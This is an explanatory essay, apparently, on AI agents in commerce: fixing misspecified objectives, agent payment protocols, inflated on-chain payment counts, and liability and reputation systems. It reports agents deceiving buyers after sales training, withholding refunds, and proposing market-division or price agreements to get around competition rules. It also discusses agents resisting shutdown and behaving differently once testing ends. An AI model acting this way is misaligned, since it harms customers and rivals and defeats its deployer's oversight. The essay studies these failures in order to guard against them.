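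The trained model was also more persuasive to people. When El and Zou showed participants pairs of sales pitches by Llama, the participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated result. The experiment had no later stage in which buyers could return a case that isn't silicone and leave a bad review, which in a real market could train a model not to make false claims.

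### Repairing the objective

The shop owner could change her agent's objective or its limits in several ways. The table compares them using her own valuation.

| Change | Split between profit and care | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 0 | 3.16 |
| Add care to the objective at half its real weight | 8 and 2 | 4.24 |
| Forbid the agent to reduce care | 6 and 4 | 4.45 |
| Let the owner redirect the agent after every unit | 5 and 5 | 4.47 |

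Adding care to the objective helps a great deal, even with the wrong weight, but in practice deployers also have to measure care, which is harder. If the shop measures it by customer ratings, the agent may learn to ask only satisfied customers for a rating. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems apply to any objective that leaves something out, so adding two omitted things doesn't protect a third that is still missing.

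A deployer can instead train the agent on people's judgements. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists learning from human comparisons as one response to misspecified objectives. But El and Zou also trained their models on comparisons, made by simulated customers who could not check whether the case was silicone. Comparisons help only if the people who make them know and care about what the deployer wants to protect. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also lists limiting how hard an agent optimises. The shop owner would get 4.45 if the agent stopped once it had used the idle units, but she would have to know when it had reached that point.

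### Rules about what the agent must not do

Forbidding the agent to reduce care brings the owner within 1% of the best result, even if she doesn't know how much care is worth. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an agent that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged can raise its score only by making the person better off, provided its objective values the remaining attributes correctly. They acknowledge that this is hard in practice because there are many omitted attributes and nobody has a full list of them.

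Firms can at least prohibit the failures they have already seen. TechRepublic recommends that instructions to maximise profit also ban agents from making false claims to business partners, coordinating prices with competitors, retaliating against complaints and refusing valid refunds. It cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the most extreme behaviour in every model tested. In the pricing experiments described earlier, an instruction not to collude lowered prices almost to the sellers' costs.

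El and Zou's models produced more falsehoods after training, despite explicit instructions to stay truthful. A rule in the prompt may therefore affect a model's behavior less than what training rewarded, so a deployer who retrains a model on sales figures should test again whether it follows its rules.

A rule can also miss conduct that has the same effect as what it bans. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing might be illegal, then proposed that the sellers divide the products between them. A ban on agreed prices would not cover this, although it would also reduce competition. A ban on any agreement with competitors would cover it, but would also rule out harmless deals, such as buying spare stock from a rival.

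### Uncertainty about the goal

Some researchers want the agent to treat its instructions as evidence of what the deployer wants, not as the goal itself. Suppose a customer requests a $20 refund. The agent estimates an 80% chance that the deployer would be right to refuse, which would save her $20, and a 20% chance that refusing would cost her $40 overall because the customer would tell others.

| Agent's choice | Expected gain to the owner |
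|---|---|
| Pay the refund | $0 |
| Refuse | 0.8 × $20 − 0.2 × $40 = $8 |
| Ask the owner, who knows which case it is | 0.8 × $20 = $16 |

Asking is better than refusing if it takes less than $8 of the owner's time. An agent certain of the first case would see no benefit in asking. The same reasoning applies to shutdown in the off-switch game, a 2017 model in which an agent that is unsure whether its plan is good for a person can gain by letting that person stop it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield count this model among efforts to design agents that do not resist shutdown or changes to their reward.

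The calculation requires the agent to care about the owner's gain. An agent that maximises its bank balance has nothing to be uncertain about, because a refund lowers the balance by $20 either way. The agent must also consider it possible that refusing would do harm, and the owner must be able to judge the case correctly.

An agent may not act cautiously even when it doubts that an action is allowed. In one run, Fable 5 noted that it was unsure whether an explicit pricing agreement would break competition rules, then reasoned that the worst outcome was a rival ignoring its proposal. It reasoned as if breaking the rules would have no bad consequences, so under that reasoning it had nothing to gain by checking whether the proposal was allowed.

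### Asking the deployer as the work goes on

Even an agent without doubts can do well if a person revises its objective often enough. In the last row of the earlier table, the owner first has the agent use one idle unit for profit. Profit then has five units and care has four, so another unit would add more value in care than in profit. She changes the objective to care, the agent uses the other idle unit, and she stops it at the best possible split.

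Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this works more generally if the person chooses the attributes that currently matter most and the agent doesn't waste resources or make large changes between reviews. For example, if the shop's agent moved six units before the first review, care would already be at zero. If the agent might also destroy resources for tiny gains, only switching it off at once guarantees against a loss. In their most favourable result, which combines both remedies, the person picks the attributes that currently matter most and least at each review, and the agent trades between those two while leaving all others unchanged. Repeating this leads to the best possible outcome.

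These proofs assume that the person sees the state of the world and knows what it is worth to her. An owner who sees only the bank balance can't tell that refunds have stopped. She would also need a record of complaints, preferably one that the agent can't edit.

The owner also can't review everything. TechRepublic suggests requiring approval for actions that affect outsiders, such as refusing a refund or changing a price, when they exceed a set amount. Most of what Opus 5 did would have fallen below a limit on each action, because Opus 5 withheld many small refunds. A weekly limit on the total amount of refunds refused would alert the owner to the pattern.

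The Arena did not test whether any of this works, because the management replied only with an automated message. An agent that asked for help would have spent tokens and received no guidance.

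## Payment, spending limits and legal responsibility

In the vending simulations, a cheated rival could only complain to management, which never acted. Firms whose agents trade with real money need better protection. A seller has to know who is buying and whether the buyer's agent may spend the money. The money has to arrive, both sides need a record of what they agreed, and somebody has to bear the loss if the deal goes wrong. When a person pays by card, the bank and the shop provide most of this, and the cardholder can ask the bank to reverse the charge.

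Cards don't suit the smallest purchases that agents make, such as a database query for 1 cent, because the fixed fee that a merchant usually pays on each card payment is many times larger than the price. *Machine payments*, a guide for sellers from the payment company Stripe, lists a minimum of 50 cents for a card payment and 1 cent for a stablecoin payment. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer aims to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. People transfer it on a blockchain, a public record of payments that many computers maintain.

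### A one-cent payment under x402

The x402 protocol, launched in May 2025, uses a status code that the web's engineers reserved in 1997. A status code is the number a web server sends with each reply, such as 404 for a missing page, and 402 means "Payment Required". Suppose an agent wants a company's credit record from a data service that charges 1 cent. The steps below follow descriptions by PayAI and Cloudflare, two companies that support the protocol.

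1. The agent requests the record from the service's web server.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a list of the payments it accepts. Each entry gives an amount, a currency, a blockchain and an address for the money.
3. The agent picks an entry and signs an authorisation to transfer 1 cent to that address.
4. The agent sends its request again with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The server checks the authorisation, or asks an outside company called a facilitator to check it.
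6. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain.
7. The server sends the record, along with confirmation of the payment.

The exchange takes only two requests and two replies, as Polygon's *How it works* points out, and the agent needs no account with the seller. But the seller learns only the address that paid, not who owns it, and no step checks whether the credit record is correct. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the facilitator passes the transfer on, pays the network's fee and never returns funds. A cheated buyer therefore depends on the seller's goodwill for a refund, though if it lost only 1 cent, it can stop buying there.

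### A desk under Google's protocol

A buyer has more to lose on a desk. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 for purchases that need proof of what the buyer authorised. It splits the mandate into two parts, one for the goods and one for the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how a purchase works when the buyer is not there to approve it:

1. The buyer asks an agent to find a desk for up to $200. The agent drafts two open mandates. One limits the shops and goods, and the other limits the payment.
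2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs ordinary code instead of a language model, shows the buyer these limits, and the buyer signs. The mandates include the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The agent finds a desk for $199, and the shop sends a signed checkout with the details.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this purchase. A digital fingerprint of the checkout ties the payment to it, so nobody can attach the payment to a different order.
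5. The company that holds the buyer's card details compares the payment with the limits. If it fits, the company releases a payment credential. The shop checks the order against the mandate for the goods.
6. The shop's payment processor checks the credential and takes the money. The agent receives signed receipts for the order and the payment.

If the buyer is present, they see the desk and its price and sign the closed mandates themselves. In either case, ordinary code has to make the checks, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker.

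The sample in AP2's *Payment Mandate* has the same amounts. Its open mandate is valid for an hour, and the agent signs for a $199 payment 13 seconds after the mandate's start time.

The mandates and receipts give both sides strong evidence of what the buyer approved and what the shop offered. AP2 leaves it to others to decide how to use that evidence in a dispute. If the buyer complains that the desk wobbles, the record proves that the agent had authority to buy it, which may help the shop more than the buyer.

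### Limits, settlement and reversals

Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in March 2026. MPP also uses status code 402 but accepts cards as well as stablecoins. Mastercard followed in June with Agent Pay for Machines. More than 30 companies support it, including Stripe, Coinbase and Cloudflare.

| System | Limit on spending | How the seller gets paid | Who can reverse a payment |
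|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | The agent signs each amount | Stablecoin transfer | The seller, by sending money back |
| MPP, single stablecoin payment | The agent signs each amount | Immediate transfer | The seller, by sending money back |
| MPP, session | The buyer's deposit | The seller claims what the agent has signed for | Unclaimed money returns automatically; the seller decides on the rest |
| MPP, card | A token with usage and expiry limits | Through Stripe | The seller, through Stripe |
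| Agent Pay for Machines | A limit recorded on a blockchain | Mastercard guarantees settlement | No rule in the launch documents |

A session suits an agent that makes many small purchases from one seller. Suppose the agent deposits $10 and buys 150 answers at 1 cent each. It signs a voucher for the running total with each request. The seller submits the last voucher and collects $1.50, and the other $8.50 returns to the agent. If the seller never claims anything, the whole deposit returns. But MPP has no refund procedure for money the seller has claimed, so 150 useless answers still cost the agent $1.50 unless the seller agrees to a refund.

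Buyers who pay by card can normally also dispute a charge with their bank. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* warns that the dispute rules assume a single clear order placed at human speed. If an agent pays a second agent that has already paid a third, there is no settled way to reverse the chain of payments.

In Mastercard's system, a business approves a plan and a spending limit. Its agent then pays suppliers with vouchers, which the suppliers combine and submit for settlement. Mastercard (2026) promises that every agent will have credentials and that the system will enforce the limits automatically. The settlement guarantee protects suppliers against nonpayment but doesn't protect the business against bad work.

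### How much agents actually buy

Because x402 payments are public, researchers can count them. Ling and colleagues studied payments on Base, the blockchain that carries most of them, over 280 days from September 2025 to June 2026. They counted transfers that left the technical trace of an x402 payment and passed through a known facilitator.

| Source | Payments covered | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
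| Ling and colleagues | x402 on Base, to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | x402 on Solana, same period | 49.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Artemis, for Visa | x402, to 21 April 2026, without identified tests and fake trades | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Artemis, for Visa | MPP, its first weeks, with the same exclusions | 115,000 | $25,000 |

Visa's totals work out to an average payment of about 14 cents on x402 and 22 cents on MPP, although Visa describes the average on both protocols as a fraction of a cent. Most payments are smaller than the average. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) quotes a finding by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis that 87% of payments were for 10 cents or less.

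Many of these payments don't represent trade between independent parties. An operator can put $1 into each of 100 wallets, use them to pay a service it also owns, and then send the money back to the wallets to be spent again. With that $100, the operator can generate millions of payments, and the facilitator pays the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that someone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments on Base for about $356,000 in fees, or a quarter of a cent each.

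To look for such loops, the researchers traced the money into and out of each wallet. They classified 21.2% of the payments as fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money never left a closed group of wallets. Another 63.8% took place within groups of wallets that appeared to be linked, for example by a shared source of funds. Some of these groups could be the internal accounts of a legitimate platform, but payments within them still aren't sales to outsiders. Only 15%, about 20.5 million payments, reached someone outside any group they could identify.

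Fictitious trade made up 54% of the value, so at most $20.3 million could be real. Only $187,861, or about $670 a day, can be shown to have reached a service listed in the protocol's main catalogue. The true amount could be anywhere between these two figures. Even real payments might come from a fixed script instead of a language model, because both leave the same trace.

Artemis, an analytics firm, also removes what it considers artificial activity, but its total for x402 is over five times the 20.5 million that Ling and colleagues couldn't link to a group. According to Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon*, Artemis labelled 64% of payments as artificial between November 2025 and February 2026, and doesn't publish its full method because operators might use it to avoid detection. An article on the crypto exchange MEXC's site puts Artemis's estimate at roughly half. The number of payments is a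 proxy objective that operators can raise cheaply, so it is a poor measure of how much agents trade.

Supply is also limited. The catalogue listed 25,163 paid resources on Base, but these shared just 811 payment recipients. Only 249 of those recipients had ever earned $10 or more.

Vendors expect much more. Mastercard's chief product officer predicts a "superbloom of AI business models", and the head of Alchemy, one of its partners, expects most transactions never to involve a person. Both companies would profit if these forecasts came true. However, x402 counts leave out shopping agents' card purchases, which researchers can't observe in the same way.

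### What a spending limit can and cannot enforce

A limit works well when software can check it. AP2's mandates can restrict the amount, the payee, the goods, the date, the number of purchases and the total. In Magentic Marketplace, a list of approved payees would have stopped agents from paying a manipulative business not on the list.

Suppose an office tells its agent never to let the printer run out of toner. The office uses one cartridge every few months. The agent orders a $190 cartridge every week for five weeks, and each order passes every check.

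| Limit in the mandate | The agent's orders |
|---|---|
| Up to $200 per order | $190 |
| Five approved shops | One of the five |
| Toner for the office's printer | The right toner |
| One order a week | One order a week |
| $1,000 in total | $950 |

The office needed only one cartridge and could have bought the same one from another approved shop for $120, but it spent $950. The agent did what it was told, since each extra cartridge makes running out less likely. The total limit still helped by stopping the agent after five orders. A limit of one order would have prevented the waste, but it would also have kept the agent from replacing that cartridge when it ran out.

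AP2 lets designers add new kinds of limits, as long as each comes with an exact method for checking it. To enforce a rule against buying toner the office already has, the company checking the payment would need to know what toner the office has in stock.

Separate limits can also add up to more than the deployer intended. If an agent may spend $100 with each payee, adding ten payees lets it spend another $1,000. The payment company Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before anyone can add a payee. Someone has to track total spending against that ceiling. If two companies each check the same $1,000 budget without sharing records, the agent could spend $2,000.

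A spending limit doesn't restrict what an agent promises. Suppose a furniture maker's agent agrees to sell 1,000 desks at $100 each when each costs $180 to make. The agent has spent nothing, but its deployer could lose $80,000.

### Who pays for a bad contract

Under current US law, the furniture maker would probably have to deliver the desks or pay damages. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed it. The law treats the program as its user's tool. A human sales agent who exceeded her authority might have to pay the buyer herself, but software can't owe money or appear in court.

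The furniture maker could still argue that the price was a mistake and that the buyer knew it. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered this argument in 2020 in *Quoine v B2C2*, a case about programs that had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The court ruled that the exchange had no right to reverse the trades. It decided whether the seller knew about the mistake by looking at what the seller's programmer knew when he wrote the program. That test is harder to apply to a language model, since nobody decides in advance what price it will accept.

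Businesses have had little success blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's false statement about refunds and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or how much of it was their fault.

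The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software, apply to products sold from December 2026. Under these rules, people can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a purely financial loss such as overpaying for a desk. The March 2026 order against Perplexity's shopping agent concerned its access to Amazon's site, not responsibility for what it bought.

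Holding the deployer responsible makes sense because the deployer chooses the agent, can test it and sets its limits. It also means the other side doesn't have to work out why a language model made an offer. But a small business may be unable to predict how its agent will behave, while the developer that trained the agent may be better able to fix it. Developers' terms of service commonly limit how much of the loss a deployer can recover from them. Deployer responsibility also doesn't help a seller that can't find the deployer behind an x402 address.

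### Registration and legal personhood

One solution is to register every trading agent to a person or company that accepts responsibility for it. A cheated buyer would then know whom to sue. Registration also fits existing law, since it doesn't change who is liable. But registration would create paperwork for honest deployers, and dishonest ones could register agents to companies with no assets. Deployers can also copy an agent in seconds and run it from another country.

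A more radical proposal would make the agent a legal person, as a corporation is. It could own money, make contracts in its own name and be sued, and a court could seize its assets. Victims wouldn't have to trace the deployer, and sellers could check how much money backed the agent's promises. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI legal personhood.

The main objection is that a deployer could give the agent very little money and let others bear its losses. For example, a deal might have a 90% chance of earning the deployer $500 and a 10% chance of earning nothing and costing another firm $20,000.

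| What a court can take | Deployer's expected gain |
|---|---|
| Enough to cover the whole loss | −$1,550 |
| $4,500 | $0 |
| $1,000 | $350 |

A deployer with full liability would refuse the deal. If a court can take only the agent's $1,000, the deal is worth making for the deployer, even though it destroys $1,550 of value on average. The law could require each agent to hold a larger deposit. In this case, the deposit would have to be at least $4,500 to discourage the deal and $20,000 to compensate the victim in full. Either amount would tie up a lot of money for an agent that sells 1-cent answers. Insurance would be cheaper, but insurers would need to know how often such agents cause losses.

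In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) support giving AI systems property and contract rights, but for a different reason. They argue that highly capable systems with their own goals would have more reason to cooperate with people if they could own things and enforce agreements. Their argument doesn't depend on making today's agents pay for bad contracts.

### Why a fine may not deter an agent

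The calculation above assumes that someone minds losing the money. A person minds paying a $1,000 fine because she could have spent the money on other things. But losing money doesn't count against the objective of an agent that maximises the number of deals it closes, so the agent would accept the risky deal whether a court could take $1,000 or $1 million.

A fine can deter an agent from misconduct if it reduces the number that the agent maximises, the agent expects it, and it comes soon enough. An agent that maximises its balance on 31 December would ignore a fine due in January. A fine can also give the deployer a reason to rewrite the objective, tighten the limits or switch the agent off, but it then has to cost the deployer more than the agent's misconduct earns.

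A deposit can compensate the victim regardless of anyone's objective. It also makes running thousands of fake agents expensive, because each one needs its own deposit.

### Reputation and licences

Agents that can't sue each other might rely on reputation. ERC-8004, a standard that went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, lets anyone register an agent and lets customers rate it on a public record. By mid-May, it had over 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings on three blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all of them.

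| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents with a valid file and a working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers that appeared to be coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid ratings once the fakes were removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

The standard forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from another wallet. One remedy is to accept ratings only from customers who can prove that they paid, but an owner can pay its own agent and get the money back, as the x402 loops show. Proof of payment would help only if the fake customer lost money by paying, for instance through a fee that isn't returned. The ratings also use different scales, so a buyer can't compare them.

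ERC-8004 also provides for independent checks of an agent's work, including checks by validators who put up money as security, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of that part on any of the three blockchains. Reputation has the same weakness as a fine, because a deployer can abandon an agent with bad ratings and register a new one for a few cents, so it works better when ratings are tied to the deployer.

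A licence could make that harder. A regulator or marketplace would test each agent before it could trade, and could withdraw the licence after misconduct, which would stop the agent from trading whatever its objective was. Mastercard's credentials could become a private version of such a licence.

Testing is the weak point of licensing, because an agent may behave well in the test and differently afterwards. An update to the model can also change the agent's behaviour, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the shopping experiments. Retesting after every update would delay useful fixes and cost small firms a larger share of their sales than large firms. A regulator could limit this burden by licensing only agents that handle large sums or other people's savings.

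### Separating agent markets from the human economy

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose deciding how closely to connect agent markets to the rest of the economy. They call a market permeable if money and its effects pass easily between the agents and the outside world. They expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to emerge unless people deliberately design a different one. Payments are already moving in that direction, since agents using x402 spend tokens that people can exchange for dollars, and Stripe pays sellers in ordinary currency.

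A designer could instead give agents a currency that works only inside their market, or limit how much of it they can exchange for dollars. Suppose agents hold tokens worth $1 million, and the market exchanges at most $50,000 a day. If a manipulator tricks the agents into handing over all their tokens in an hour, it can withdraw only $50,000 that day, which gives the operator time to respond. But an honest seller that has earned $200,000 needs at least four days to withdraw it all. People who expect trouble may also rush to exchange their tokens first, much as traders may rush to sell before a trading halt.

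Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving every user's agent the same starting amount of currency, so that richer users can't simply outbid poorer ones. Equal budgets would not remove the advantage that a stronger model gave people in Anthropic's office market.

Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test these designs. A closed currency also can't keep every effect inside the market. If agents use tokens to bid for computing time, and one faulty agent buys all of it, a hospital's scheduling program may have to wait even though no one has spent any dollars.
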